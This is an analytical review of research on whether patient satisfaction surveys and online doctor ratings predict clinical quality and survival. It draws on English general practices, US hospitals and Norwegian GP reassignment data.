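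Some of the published figures fit this account. In the 2019 sample, 25.5% of the most satisfied quarter called their health excellent, compared with 17.0% of everyone else. Yet the two groups had the same median number of chronic diseases and office visits, and slightly more of the satisfied group had been in hospital. The satisfied group was also about four years older on average, so its members may have been a little healthier than others their age. Among patients with the same self-rated health, those with more chronic diseases and more hospital stays were somewhat more likely to be in the most satisfied quarter, as one would expect if some sick people were cheerful about both their health and their doctors. The 2012 data point the other way. In one analysis that left out the physical health score, patients with fewer than three chronic diseases were more likely to be highly satisfied.

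Adding diagnoses and use of care later does not settle the dispute, because the analysis still included self-rated health. The diagnoses were also crude. Jerant and colleagues found that adding cancer and listing each disease separately made little difference, but a yes-or-no record of cancer cannot distinguish a cured patient from a dying one. A more useful check would adjust for medical records and test results but not self-rated health. The case for harm would be stronger if the link between satisfaction and death remained, and temperament would be a likely explanation if it disappeared.

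Leaving out self-rated health could also mislead. Patients who called their health poor had more than four times the odds of death of those who called it excellent, even after adjustment for the other health scores, so their answers clearly reflect real differences in health. Satisfied patients may truly be healthier, in which case the demographic analysis would hide any harm from their care. If they are partly healthier and partly just more cheerful, the true figure lies between 0.91 and 1.57.

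Jerant and colleagues defended their second step by noting that it matches the adjustment recommended for CAHPS scores. But that adjustment is meant to make comparisons between doctors fair, so it makes sense for it to cover anything that affects how generously patients answer, including temperament. A study of deaths needs to adjust for how ill the patients are, and the same question may be less suited to that.

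### What a negative correlation can support

The direction of the link also depends on what patients report. A month before the 2012 study, three of the same researchers published *Primary Care Attributes and Mortality* (Jerant, Fenton and Franks, 2012), which found the opposite result. It used 2000 to 2005 data from the same survey on whether patients had a regular source of care that dealt with new problems, offered preventive care and referrals, was open at night and on weekends, and listened to them when choosing treatments. Patients who reported all of these had a lower death rate than those who reported none, with a hazard ratio of 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98).

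The comparison is imperfect because people without a regular source of care scored zero. When they were excluded, the ratio was similar, at 0.81, but no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for self-rated health may have distorted this result too, in the other direction. People who reported more of these features also reported worse health. If some of them were worriers who saw doctors regularly and underrated their health, the adjustment would make regular care look more protective than it was.

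*The Association of Longitudinal and Interpersonal Continuity of Care* followed 1,219 Medicare patients for five years and also found lower mortality among those who reported better continuity in their relationship with a doctor. Most measures of continuity based on insurance claims, which do not depend on patients' opinions, showed no such link.

The surveys behind the dispute therefore give little support to the claim that pleasing patients makes them die sooner. They support the narrower claim that, among people who describe their health similarly, those who are happier with their care die somewhat sooner. Harmful treatment, hidden illness, extra attention near the end of life, or a cheerful temperament could explain this. As at the Air Force Academy, the evidence that high ratings failed to predict better results is stronger than the evidence that they predicted worse ones.

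The 2019 demographic analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.91 for death among satisfied patients, but its interval ranged from 27% lower odds to 14% higher. Patients were rating everyone who had treated them, so the surveys cannot show whether more patients die under highly rated doctors or in highly rated hospitals. Research that compares providers is often more favourable to ratings. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a review, found that better patient experiences tend to go with better clinical outcomes.

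## Patient surveys compared with clinical quality in general practices and hospitals

Death rates are an imprecise test of patient ratings, because most people survive mediocre care and some die despite excellent care. A more direct test is whether highly rated doctors and hospitals follow clinical guidelines more often. They do, but only slightly. In two very large studies, one of English general practices and one of American hospitals, the correlation between overall ratings and clinical quality works out at around .15.

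### General practices in England

*Relationship Between Clinical Quality and Patient Experience* (Llanwarne, Abel and colleagues, 2013) compared patient ratings with clinical quality in 7,759 general practices. The ratings came from the national GP Patient Survey, and the clinical scores from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a national scheme that pays practices for meeting targets. The researchers ranked the practices on each measure and correlated the ranks, which stops a few extreme practices from dominating the result.

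All the correlations were positive and most were statistically significant, though with this many practices even a correlation of about .02 would be. The highest was .18, and more than half were .11 or less. With a correlation of .11, a patient who picks the higher-rated of two practices has a 54% chance of getting the one with the better clinical score.

Clinical quality correlated most strongly with access, at .18 for being able to book ahead, .17 for seeing a preferred doctor, .16 for getting through on the phone and .15 for getting an urgent appointment. Its correlation with overall satisfaction was also .15, but its correlations with the interpersonal side of care were very low. One plausible reason is that good clinical scores depend on organisation. A practice that tracks who is due for a blood pressure check probably answers its phones too, but a kind and attentive doctor may work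 in a disorganised practice.

The true links may be somewhat stronger than these figures. The scheme gives every practice a reason to reach the targets, which narrows the differences between practices, and a practice's survey score depends partly on who happened to reply.

Rao, Clarke and colleagues (2006) asked patients directly about technical quality in a smaller English study, *Patients' own assessments of quality of primary care*. Their questionnaire covered the doctor's medical knowledge, the thoroughness of examinations, and whether the doctor ordered tests when needed, made the right diagnosis and prescribed the right treatment. In 18 practices in and around Basildon, in south-east England, 3,487 patients aged 65 or over completed it, a response rate of 76%.

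Research nurses then checked thousands of patients' records to see whether the practice had measured the patient's blood pressure in the past five years, whether patients with high blood pressure had it under control, and whether those aged 75 or over had received a flu vaccination. The table shows how practices' average ratings for technical quality correlated with their other ratings and with the records.

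| Compared with patients' ratings of technical quality | Correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients' ratings of doctors' communication | .85 | .64 to .94 |
| Patients' ratings of doctors' interpersonal skills | .88 | .69 to .95 |
| Patients' trust in doctors | .87 | .69 to .95 |
| Records: blood pressure measured | .22 | -.28 to .62 |
| Records: high blood pressure controlled | .30 | -.19 to .67 |
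| Records: flu vaccination | -.05 | -.50 to .43 |

Rao and colleagues think that patients asked to rate technical quality rely on what they feel able to judge. The contrast in the table slightly exaggerates this, because the first three rows compare answers that the same people gave on the same form, and a practice with unusually generous patients would score well on all of them.

The intervals for the records are also wide. They come from only 17 practices, after the researchers excluded an outlier, and including it changes the correlation for flu vaccination from -.05 to -.32. The study was designed to detect correlations of about .6, so it could easily have missed a moderate link. The practices varied widely, having measured blood pressure in 51% to 95% of their older patients and vaccinated 16% to 63%, so a narrow range of quality does not explain the results.

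### Older patients and their medical records

Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, compared each patient's ratings with the clinical quality of that patient's care. They studied 236 people aged 65 or over who were at risk of declining health and belonged to one of two American managed care plans. Using medical records and some interviews, they scored 13 months of each person's care against 207 indicators covering 22 conditions, including pneumonia, heart disease and urinary incontinence. The patients rated their care with questions from a CAHPS survey. Hays also defended the CAHPS surveys in the dispute over mortality.

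Patients who reported better communication gave higher overall ratings. Technical quality was not significantly related to these ratings after adjustment for communication and patient characteristics.

RAND (2006), the research organisation that led the study, emphasised a different comparison in its press release. Patients rated their care about 9 out of 10 on average but received the recommended care only 55% of the time. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee good care, but patients could all rate too generously and still give better care higher scores.

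The full title of Chang and colleagues' paper says that ratings are "not associated" with technical quality, which is a bit too strong for a sample of 236 patients. If the true correlation were .1, a simple test on a sample of that size would miss it about two times in three. The result is therefore compatible with the weak positive links that Llanwarne and colleagues later found in nearly 8,000 practices.

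### American hospitals

Most of the evidence in favour of surveys comes from hospitals. In March 2008 the US government published the first national results of HCAHPS, the hospital version of CAHPS. *Patients' Perception of Hospital Care in the United States* (Jha, Orav and colleagues, 2008) combined these results with data on 24 recommended actions for treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia and for preventing surgical complications. A hospital's clinical score is the percentage of times its staff took a recommended action when they should have.

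Of the 4,032 hospitals that reported any quality data, 2,429 had survey results. Jha and colleagues sorted the hospitals with survey results into quarters by the share of patients who rated the hospital 9 or 10 out of 10. They compared the quarters' clinical scores, adjusting for size, region, urban or rural location, ownership, teaching status, nurse staffing and the share of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

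| Condition | Lowest-rated quarter | Second | Third | Highest-rated quarter | Approximate r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart attack | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 95.3 | .17 |
| Heart failure | 82.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | .12 |
| Pneumonia | 88.5 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 90.8 | .16 |
| Surgery | 82.8 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 85.7 | .14 |

Clinical scores rose with ratings for all four, and Jha and colleagues concluded that hospitals need not trade one for the other. They did not report correlations, so the last column is a rough estimate from their published averages. On a bell curve, the average of the top quarter is 2.54 standard deviations above the average of the bottom quarter, so dividing the gap in clinical scores (in standard deviations) by 2.54 gives an approximate r. For heart attacks, the gap is 1.8 points and the standard deviation is 4.2, so r is about .43/2.54, or .17.

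These values are in the same range as the English ones. The American result looks more encouraging mainly because it is a comparison of the top and bottom of the ranking rather than a single correlation.

More than half of each gap is between the lowest-rated quarter of hospitals and the next quarter up. For heart failure and pneumonia, the top two quarters are almost identical. A patient would therefore gain more by avoiding the worst-rated hospitals than by seeking out the best-rated ones. This fits Pedersen and colleagues' argument that dissatisfaction is more informative than satisfaction.

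Better nurse staffing could improve both patient ratings and clinical quality. In the best-staffed quarter of hospitals, 65.9% of patients gave their hospital a 9 or 10, compared with 60.5% in the worst-staffed quarter. More nurses can answer call bells faster and may catch complications earlier, although Jha and colleagues note that research on staffing and clinical quality is mixed. The link between ratings and clinical scores remained after they adjusted for the number of nurses, but they had no measure of the nurses' skill or how well they were managed.

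A patient choosing a hospital can treat a high rating as a weak sign that the hospital is well run, whether or not good management explains the link between ratings and clinical quality. But a manager who raises ratings without improving management, for example by serving better food, has no reason to expect clinical care to improve too.

A later study of 927 hospitals, *The relationship between patients' perception of care* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010), found stronger links, with correlations between .15 and .63 for the overall rating and willingness to recommend. At .63, the higher-rated of two hospitals would have the better clinical score 72% of the time. Using separate data for medical and surgical services may have helped, because a hospital-wide rating mixes the opinions of surgery patients with those of pneumonia patients and so is a poor match for a score on either kind of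 care. The upper end of the range is far above anything in the English data and should not be treated as typical.

### Counting results instead of pooling them

Supporters of patient surveys often cite *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013), which covers 55 studies. It found 429 positive associations between patient experience and safety or effectiveness, and 127 cases with no association. Only one of the 40 individual studies it assessed in detail found a negative association.

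In this tally, Doyle and colleagues counted statistical results rather than studies. They counted an association as positive when a measure of experience, typically an overall rating, had a statistically significant link with one or more outcomes in the direction they expected. If a study reported several closely related aspects of experience, such as listening and empathy, they counted them once. They left out studies with fewer than 50 subjects.

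A count of significant results depends heavily on sample size. In a study of 7,759 practices, a correlation of .11 is easily significant, so it would count as a positive association. In a study of 17 practices, a correlation has to exceed .48 to be significant, so the .30 that Rao and colleagues found for blood pressure control would count as no association. A pooled effect size, like the ones for student ratings, would give an average correlation. A dean or hospital manager can't tell from the tally of 429 to 127 whether that average would be .05 or .5.

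The results also overlap and cover very different things. One meta-analysis in the review found that better communication went with better adherence to treatment in 125 of 127 studies, which could account for more than a quarter of the positive results. Adherence is important, but it doesn't show whether the doctor prescribed the right treatment. Doyle and colleagues call the evidence on technical quality mixed. They also warn that journals may have preferred positive findings, as journals apparently did with student ratings.

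Medicine seems to have no meta-analysis of how patient satisfaction relates to technical quality, though one may exist. For student ratings, Cohen and Uttl and colleagues have each published pooled estimates. AHRQ, the American agency behind the CAHPS surveys, received a request for a comprehensive review of patient experience and outcomes but did not pursue it because Doyle and colleagues had already covered the topic. Addo, Mykletun and Olsen (2026), in *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, searched seven databases for hospital studies but summarised the results in words rather than pooling them.

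A related meta-analysis, *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*, found a large correlation between patients' trust and their satisfaction, and somewhat smaller correlations between trust and healthy behaviour, quality of life and symptoms. Its summary estimates showed signs of upward bias. None of these outcomes measures whether the care was correct, and patients may trust their doctors more because they feel better.

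The newest review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable than the 2013 one. It examined 30 studies from 2000 to 2023, all in hospitals or other secondary care. Seven found consistent positive links between experience and safety, six found none, and seventeen had mixed results. Among the mixed ones, seven leaned towards a link, five leaned against one, and five depended on the method of analysis. No study linked worse experience to better safety. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They declare that they all work for a charity that sells patient surveys.

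Their review also defines safety broadly. Twelve of the studies measured safety culture, usually by asking hospital staff how safe they thought their workplace was. Of the eighteen that looked at errors, complications and similar events, three found consistent links, eleven had mixed results and four found none.

King and colleagues suggest that specific questions may detect safety problems better than overall ratings do. All six studies that found no link used only overall measures, but so did five of the seven that found consistent links. According to King and colleagues' figures, the 30 studies divide as follows.

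| Measure of experience | Consistent link | Mixed | No link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rating only | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| At least one specific aspect | 2 | 12 | 0 |

Chance would produce roughly this pattern. A study that tests ten questions will nearly always find a link for some but not others, which puts it in the middle column. The table is therefore weak evidence that specific questions are more accurate.

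### Hospital safety grades

*Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,390 hospitals' HCAHPS scores from 2023, on a scale of 1 to 5, with their safety grades from the Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit. Hospitals with better safety grades had better HCAHPS scores on almost every measure, including doctors' communication.

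| Leapfrog grade | Hospitals | Overall rating | Nurse communication | Doctor communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 407 | 3.34 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| B | 312 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 3.19 |
| C | 573 | 2.77 | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| D | 91 | 2.20 | 2.47 | 2.42 |
| F | 7 | 1.57 | 2.14 | 1.71 |

The gradient is steep, but the Leapfrog grade doesn't measure technical quality alone. Hospitals report some of the data themselves, and other rating schemes often rate hospitals differently. Leapfrog has also included several HCAHPS communication scores in its grade, so some of the agreement between the grade and patient ratings is built in.

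Kang and colleagues then put all ten survey scores and the number of beds into one model to predict which hospitals had an A. Each extra point for nurse communication or for willingness to recommend the hospital raised the odds of an A by 54%. Each extra point for doctor communication lowered the odds by 25% (odds ratio 0.75, interval 0.59 to 0.97).

Read on its own, that last figure seems to imply that hospitals are safer when their doctors communicate badly. The grade-by-grade averages show the opposite, and Kang and colleagues warn against the inference. The reversal probably comes from putting overlapping scores into the same model. Suppose nurse and doctor communication correlate at .8, and safety correlates at .3 with the nurse score and .2 with the doctor score. When a regression includes both, the standardised coefficient for doctors is

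(.2 − .8 × .3)/(1 − .8²) = −.11

The coefficient for doctor communication is negative even though safer hospitals have better doctor communication. The regression in effect estimates what a higher doctor score predicts about safety when the nurse score stays the same. In this example, hospitals where doctors score well compared with nurses have relatively weak nursing scores, and nursing has the stronger link with safety.

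Scores for different aspects of care overlap heavily in real surveys too. In Jha and colleagues' data, the correlation between nurse communication and pain control was .84, and more than half of the correlations between different parts of the survey were above .6. When scores overlap this much, researchers can't reliably use a model to tell which aspect of care matters most. Kang and colleagues also had no data on how sick each hospital's patients were, whether it was a teaching hospital or how poor its area was.

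### Quiet rooms and friendly nurses

The sociologists Cristobal Young and Xinxiang Chen studied what affects patient satisfaction at about 3,000 American hospitals. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Patients as Consumers in the Market for Medicine* (2020), medical quality and survival rates had little effect. Quiet rooms had a larger effect than medical quality, and communication with nurses mattered far more than the hospital's death rate.

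Young and Chen call this a halo effect, in which one visible feature affects a person's judgement of everything else. Patients can see whether the room is clean and hear whether the ward is quiet, and a pleasant stay leads them to think well of the whole hospital. In a 2020 press release on Medical Xpress, Young compares the scores to Yelp reviews and says that whether a hospital can keep you alive "does not really factor into patient satisfaction scores".

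However, room quietness would be more strongly linked to satisfaction than survival is, even if patients cared about both equally. Patients report how quiet the room was on the same form they use to rate the hospital, so a cheerful or grateful patient will tend to rate both generously. Death rates come from separate records, which patients' moods don't affect.

It's also hard for a patient to notice a hospital's death rate. If 2% of patients die in one hospital and 3% in another, nearly everyone in both goes home alive. The survey leaves out those who died in hospital, and the survivors have little basis for guessing how many did.

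Nurse communication is arguably part of care rather than a hotel service, since a nurse who explains a new drug clearly may prevent an overdose at home. Counting it as hospitality makes ratings look more superficial than counting it as care would. The result for quiet rooms is better evidence that comfort raises ratings, because quiet is more clearly a comfort, although sick people do need sleep.

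Even so, the finding is consistent with the rest of the evidence. If ratings correlate with clinical quality at .15, they share only about 2% of their variance. Much of the remaining variation in ratings could come from other things, such as noise at night, the food and the manners of the staff.

### Why the estimates differ

Chang and colleagues compared individual patients, whose care scores depend partly on which few conditions they have. Most of the studies with positive results compared hospitals or practices, where averaging removes much of the noise and should raise the correlation. In Jha and colleagues' study, more than three-quarters of the hospitals had at least 300 completed surveys, so their averages were fairly precise. The correlation was still only about .15, which suggests that noisy ratings are not the main reason the link is weak.

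Only 36% of the patients who received the hospital survey answered it. If unhappy patients are less likely to reply in some hospitals than in others, comparisons between hospitals will be biased, and a larger sample won't fix that. The published scores include an adjustment for this, but Jha and colleagues couldn't be sure that the adjustment worked everywhere.

Patients can also judge some kinds of quality better than others. A patient with pneumonia usually can't tell whether the antibiotic was the recommended one, but a surgical patient can tell if the wound reopens. In studies of individual patients, those who had a complication often rated their care lower. King and colleagues describe one study in which patients with at least one adverse event in hospital gave lower ratings to their doctors, their nurses and their care overall, and another that found strong links between poor experience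 and complications after hip, knee and hernia operations. A study summarised in Monash Health's *Patient experience & quality of care* (2023) found lower satisfaction among surgical patients who had complications or had to return to hospital within 30 days. But King and colleagues also include a study in which complications after surgery hardly affected patients' experience.

Such results show that patients give lower ratings after bad outcomes, but a bad outcome doesn't always mean bad care, since good surgeons also have patients with complications. If patients blame the surgeon for bad luck or credit the surgeon for good luck, ratings will correlate with outcomes even if patients haven't judged the surgery itself.

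Some hospital studies have linked better patient ratings with lower mortality, unlike the national survey in which the most satisfied patients died sooner. Doyle and colleagues cite one study in which heart attack patients with better experiences were more likely to be alive a year after discharge, and another that linked better experience with fewer deaths in hospital. Two studies in King and colleagues' review also linked higher satisfaction with lower mortality. However, one of those two tested seven safety measures and found a link only with mortality. With that many tests, a single significant result could easily be chance.

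Patients' overall ratings of a hospital stay can also differ from their answers to detailed questions about it. *People with limiting long-term conditions report poorer experiences* found that patients were much more positive in their overall ratings, which correlated at only .46 with a score built from the detailed answers. Someone who waited hours for pain relief and left without knowing what the tablets were for may still call the care good, perhaps out of gratitude or because they expected worse. A study that relies on overall ratings would then find no link between those ratings and poor care, even though the patient had noticed the poor care.

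This seems to affect questions about technical quality most. Rao and colleagues cite a study of 106 people with type 2 diabetes that compared their answers on the same questionnaire with a blood test of long-term sugar control. Patients who gave higher scores overall tended to have better control, with a correlation of .27. For the questions about technical quality, the correlation was .13, among the lowest for any part of the questionnaire.

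### Communication as part of the care

A weak correlation with technical quality is a defect in a survey only if the survey is supposed to measure technical quality. RAND criticized patient ratings in its press release, but also described communication as one dimension of the quality of care. Doyle and colleagues note that many people value humane, empathic care for its own sake, so it would be worth measuring even if it did not affect health. On this view, a correlation of .15 means that doctors who are good at one part of the job are often not especially good at another, which is a reason to measure both.

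The records in Basildon support this argument. Practices' flu vaccination rates correlated at -.08 with how often they measured blood pressure and at .27 with how well they controlled it. These are rough estimates from 17 practices, but two accepted measures of technical quality agreed with each other no better than either agreed with patients' ratings. The weak correlations don't make vaccination rates a bad measure of vaccination. Similarly, a patient survey can measure communication well and still be a poor guide to prescribing.

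Communication can also change what happens to a patient. Doyle and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which the odds that patients followed their treatment were 1.62 times as high when their doctors had been trained in communication. This is better evidence than most of the correlations in this field because the training came before the patients' behaviour.

In another study in the same review, medical experts examined errors that patients had reported. They judged only 2% to be real clinical errors and attributed most of the others to misunderstandings or to problems with behaviour or communication. Asking these patients was nearly useless for finding wrong doses. But a patient who misunderstands how to take a drug has a problem that reviewing the prescription alone would not reveal.

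Anhang Price and colleagues see no inherent trade-off between good patient experience and good clinical care, and recommend using well-designed surveys alongside clinical measures. Llanwarne, Chang and Rao and their colleagues, whose results are much less favourable to surveys, also want institutions to use both. If surveys are valuable because they measure communication, a hospital that advertises a high score has not shown that its surgeons operate well. This reason for using surveys also doesn't apply to questionnaires like the one in Basildon, which asked older patients whether their doctor made the right diagnosis. Their answers seem mostly to have reflected whether they liked and trusted the doctor.

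## Norwegian family doctors and the reviews patients give them

Most patients in the English and American studies chose their own doctors, so a highly rated practice might have had good results because healthier people went there. Researchers can avoid this problem in Norway, where the health administration reassigns patients at random when their family doctor stops practising. *Does Your Doctor Matter?* (Ginja, Riise and colleagues, 2025) used these reassignments to estimate how much each doctor affected patients' survival, then compared the estimates with the doctors' scores on a review website. The correlation was practically zero, but the estimates for individual doctors are so noisy that even a fairly strong link could have gone unnoticed. Studies of online reviews in other countries have mostly found small links in the expected direction, or none.

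### How patients came to change doctors

Every resident of Norway has a general practitioner (GP), who treats most problems and decides which patients see a specialist. A GP has about 1,100 patients on average, and patients may switch GPs twice a year. When a GP retires, moves away or shortens their patient list, a computer randomly assigns the patients who lose their place to other local GPs with room. Neither the patients nor the new GPs have any say in the assignment.

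Ginja and colleagues followed about 92,000 people aged 55 or over who changed doctors in this way between 2006 and 2015. They left out younger patients because so few of them die. They then estimated value-added for 2,023 new GPs, much as other economists do for teachers, but with deaths in the two years after the change in place of exam marks. Their model treats each patient's outcome as a sum:

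death within two years = new doctor + old doctor + year + age + sex + chance

Death counts as 1 and survival as 0. Because the model includes the old doctor, it compares patients who came from the same practice. Suppose a GP retires and forty of the patients go to Dr A and forty to Dr B. If two of Dr A's patients die and one of Dr B's does, Dr B's death rate is 2.5 percentage points lower, though one death more or less would have changed the result.

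Patients are counted under the doctor they were randomly assigned, even if they soon switched to another, because otherwise the comparison would depend on who decided to stay. The random assignment seems to have worked, since none of 15 patient characteristics from before the assignment, including education, income and chronic illness, was significantly related to the new doctor's value-added.

### Differences too large to be real

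Ginja and colleagues report that a doctor one standard deviation better raises a patient's chance of surviving two years by 15.7 percentage points. The estimate in a 2022 version of the paper was 12.2. But only 3.1% of the patients died in that time, so even a perfect doctor could not improve the survival of typical patients by more than 3.1 points. Most of the variation in the estimates is probably due to chance.

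One reason is that most of the doctors received few patients. Only 700 of the 2,023 took on at least 25 people aged 55 or over. A doctor with 20 such patients will usually see either no deaths or one, which makes the death rate 0% or 5%.

Small numbers of patients can't be the whole explanation, though. Among the 353 doctors with at least 100 new patients, the standard deviation was still 12.8 points, whereas chance among their own patients would produce less than 2. The rest may come from the way the model links doctors. If Dr A and Dr B took patients from one practice, and Dr B and Dr C took patients from another, the model compares A with C through B, and the errors from both comparisons add up. There were 4,129 pairings of an old doctor with a new one, only about a quarter more than the minimum needed to connect them all, so many comparisons must depend on one or two small groups of patients.

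Ginja and colleagues adjusted for noise by pulling estimates based on few patients towards the average. But their formula accounts only for how many patients each doctor received, not for the errors that build up along the chain, and on average it left 94% of each estimate intact. They also compared value-added based on two-year deaths with versions based on one, three, four or five years, and found correlations from .63 to .76. These correlations offer little reassurance, because all the versions use the same patients. Someone who dies in the first year is also dead after two, so a doctor's bad luck carries over from one version to the next.

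In a better test, they recalculated each doctor's value-added without the patient in question, then used it to predict whether that patient survived. If the estimates were accurate, a doctor one standard deviation better would lower the death rate by 15.7 points. The actual difference was 1.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8.

Even that is suspiciously large. In the same analysis, a doctor one standard deviation better is estimated to prevent nearly every cancer death within two years. Among patients aged 55 to 61, the estimated reduction in deaths is 2.7 percentage points, although only 1.1% of them died. There was no effect among older patients, who had most of the deaths. These estimates are a poor guide to which doctors keep their patients alive longer, or by how much, though some surely do.

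### What the ratings could have shown

The ratings come from legelisten.no, a private website where anyone can anonymously rate a GP from 1 to 5. The GPs in the study averaged 4.1 from about 13 ratings each, and 68% of ratings were a 5.

Among the 1,747 GPs with ratings, those with value-added one standard deviation higher were rated 0.001 points lower on average, with a standard error of 0.020 and a 95% interval from about 0.04 points lower to 0.04 higher. As a correlation, the estimate is -.001, with an interval of about -.05 to .05. Even if the correlation were .05, the higher-rated of two doctors would have the better value-added only 52% of the time.

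That would count heavily against the ratings if the value-added estimates were accurate. But noise weakens a correlation, and these estimates may be mostly noise. The table shows how strong the true correlation between ratings and doctors' effects on survival could be under different assumptions about how much those effects vary.

| True standard deviation between doctors | Noise multiplies the true correlation by | Highest true correlation within the interval |
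| --- | --- | --- |
| 15.7 points (no noise) | 1.00 | .05 |
| 4.7 points | .30 | .15 |
| 1 point | .06 | .7 |

The multiplier is the true standard deviation divided by the estimated one, which is 15.7 points. The middle row comes from the prediction test. If noise is the only reason the difference fell from 15.7 points to 1.4, the true standard deviation is the square root of 15.7 × 1.4, or 4.7 points. This is still more than the death rate, so it is probably too high. The bottom row assumes that a doctor one standard deviation better prevents about a third of deaths, which would be a large effect. In that case, the study could have missed a strong relationship.

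The Norwegian result is therefore compatible with the correlation of about .15 that researchers found between official patient surveys and clinical quality. Ginja and colleagues' summary for general readers, *Can your doctor save you?* (IZA World of Labor), overstates the result by calling online ratings "completely unrelated" to doctors' effectiveness.

Hardly anything else predicted value-added either. The doctors' age, sex, qualifications, number of patients and practice habits, such as how often they ordered tests or made referrals, together explained 1% of its variance. Ginja and colleagues conclude that doctors differ mainly in abilities that the records don't capture. But we would expect the same result if the estimates were mostly noise.

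The reviewers are a further problem because they chose to post, could be of any age, and may never have met the reassigned patients' other doctors. Their ratings date from 2012 to 2020, so some came years after the deaths used to judge the doctor. Ginja and colleagues reply that patients see the published score when choosing a GP, whoever produced it. That justifies using the scores to test whether the website helps people choose, but not to test whether patients in general can recognise a good doctor.

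Survival is also only one part of a GP's work, much of which concerns back pain, low mood and other conditions that are rarely fatal within two years. Ginja and colleagues chose survival because the alternatives are ambiguous. A hospital referral, for example, may reflect vigilance or a missed diagnosis. When they used hospital visits and sick leave to measure value-added, patients of highly rated doctors had slightly less of both. All six comparisons showed this pattern, but they overlap heavily, none was significant at the 5% level, and the strongest correlation was under .05.

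### Which doctors patients choose

Norwegians who dislike their GP can switch, so their moves are further evidence of how well patients can judge quality. Ginja and colleagues found that patients did not move towards doctors with higher value-added. According to the paper's text, this analysis covers patients newly joining a doctor, but according to the table note, it covers the share of reassigned patients who later left each doctor. That share was practically the same for doctors with high and low value-added. Patients more often left male doctors, doctors aged 40 or over and doctors without a specialist qualification. Noise in the value-added estimates weakens this test as much as it weakens the test based on ratings.

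Patients moved towards highly rated doctors. For each extra point in a GP's rating, the share of new patients who had chosen to switch to that GP was about 2 percentage points higher. The ratings may not have caused this, because doctors with longer lists had lower ratings, by nearly 0.3 points for each extra 1,000 patients, and may also have had less room for new patients.

An American study, *User-Generated Physician Ratings* (Chen, 2018), has better evidence that ratings themselves attract patients. It matched nearly 37,000 doctors on the review site Yelp with Medicare records. Some Yelp users, who mostly review restaurants, are harsh about every business. A doctor who happens to attract such users will get a lower average for reasons unrelated to medicine. Chen used only the differences in ratings that came from reviewers' general harshness, and estimated that an extra star raised a doctor's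 number of Medicare patients by 1.2% and revenue by 1.9%.

These effects are small, perhaps because most Medicare patients are elderly and few of them look at Yelp. But in a survey of 1,000 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic, cited in *Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction*, 75% said they would choose a doctor on ratings alone and 88% said they would avoid one.

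### Heart surgeons, admired doctors and doctors on probation

Survival is a more direct measure of a heart surgeon's work than of a family doctor's, because a bypass operation is dangerous and one surgeon is responsible for it. Five American states publish the death rate among each surgeon's patients within 30 days of a bypass, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues (2016) looked up all 614 surgeons on review websites and found ratings for 590. Surgeons with higher ratings had very slightly lower death rates, but the correlation of -.06 was not significant (p = .13).

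The interval around that figure runs from about -.14 to .02, so the study does not rule out a weak link between higher ratings and better outcomes. Noise would have hidden part of any link here too, because the median surgeon had four reviews and a surgeon who does 100 bypasses can expect only one or two deaths at the average death rate of 1.7%. Patients were also unconscious during the most important part of the surgeon's work, and those who died could not write a review.

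In principle, other doctors can judge technical skill better than patients can. McGrath, Priestley and colleagues (2018), in *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians*, compared patients' ratings of doctors in ten large American cities with a commercial list of "Top Doctors" nominated by their peers. Overall, listed doctors had no higher ratings than the rest. Their ratings were higher in family medicine, internal medicine, paediatrics and allergy, where patients spend much time with the doctor, but not in fields such as anaesthesiology, where they spend little. The pattern is plausible, but nominations are an uncertain measure of skill, because some doctors reportedly lobby for them and a doctor may be popular with both colleagues and patients for other reasons.

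A smaller study, led by Timothy Daskivich at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, used better information about performance. It compared 78 specialists' ratings with measures of performance in their specialty and with scores from colleagues and administrators. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Online physician ratings inaccurately indicate care quality study shows*, it found no strong correlation with any of these. Of the doctors in the bottom quarter for performance, between 5% and 32% were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, depending on the website, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

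Ratings on the different websites agreed with each other. Healthcare Dive quotes the researchers' conclusion that the ratings measure something consistent that is "unrelated to performance". The consistency is a good reason to think patients were responding to something real about the doctors, such as their manner. But "unrelated" is too strong, because with only 78 people at a single medical centre, a correlation below about .22 would not have been significant.

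Reviews do somewhat better at the bottom end of quality. Murphy, Awad and colleagues (2017), in *Web-Based Physician Ratings for California Physicians on Probation*, compared 410 doctors whom the state medical board had put on probation with 818 others in the same specialties and areas. The doctors on probation averaged 3.7 stars and the others 4.0. The gap depended on the offence:

| Reason for probation | On probation | Comparison doctors |
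| --- | --- | --- |
| Incompetence | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Poor medical records | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Fraud | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Negligent prescribing | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Sexual misconduct | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Drug or alcohol addiction | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The differences in the first four rows are statistically significant. The website Healthgrades displayed the probation of most of these doctors, but their ratings were no lower than those of the doctors whose probation it didn't display. Patients were therefore probably reacting to something they had noticed themselves rather than to reading about the probation. They may have noticed something other than the incompetence. Murphy and colleagues suggest that doctors who keep poor records may be rushing through too many appointments, which patients would notice and dislike.

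The gap still gives patients little help in choosing a doctor. Doctors on probation for incompetence averaged 3.5 stars, and many competent doctors score lower. After adjusting for age and sex, Murphy and colleagues found that doctors on probation were not significantly more likely than others to have a rating below 3.

### Studies that favour online reviews

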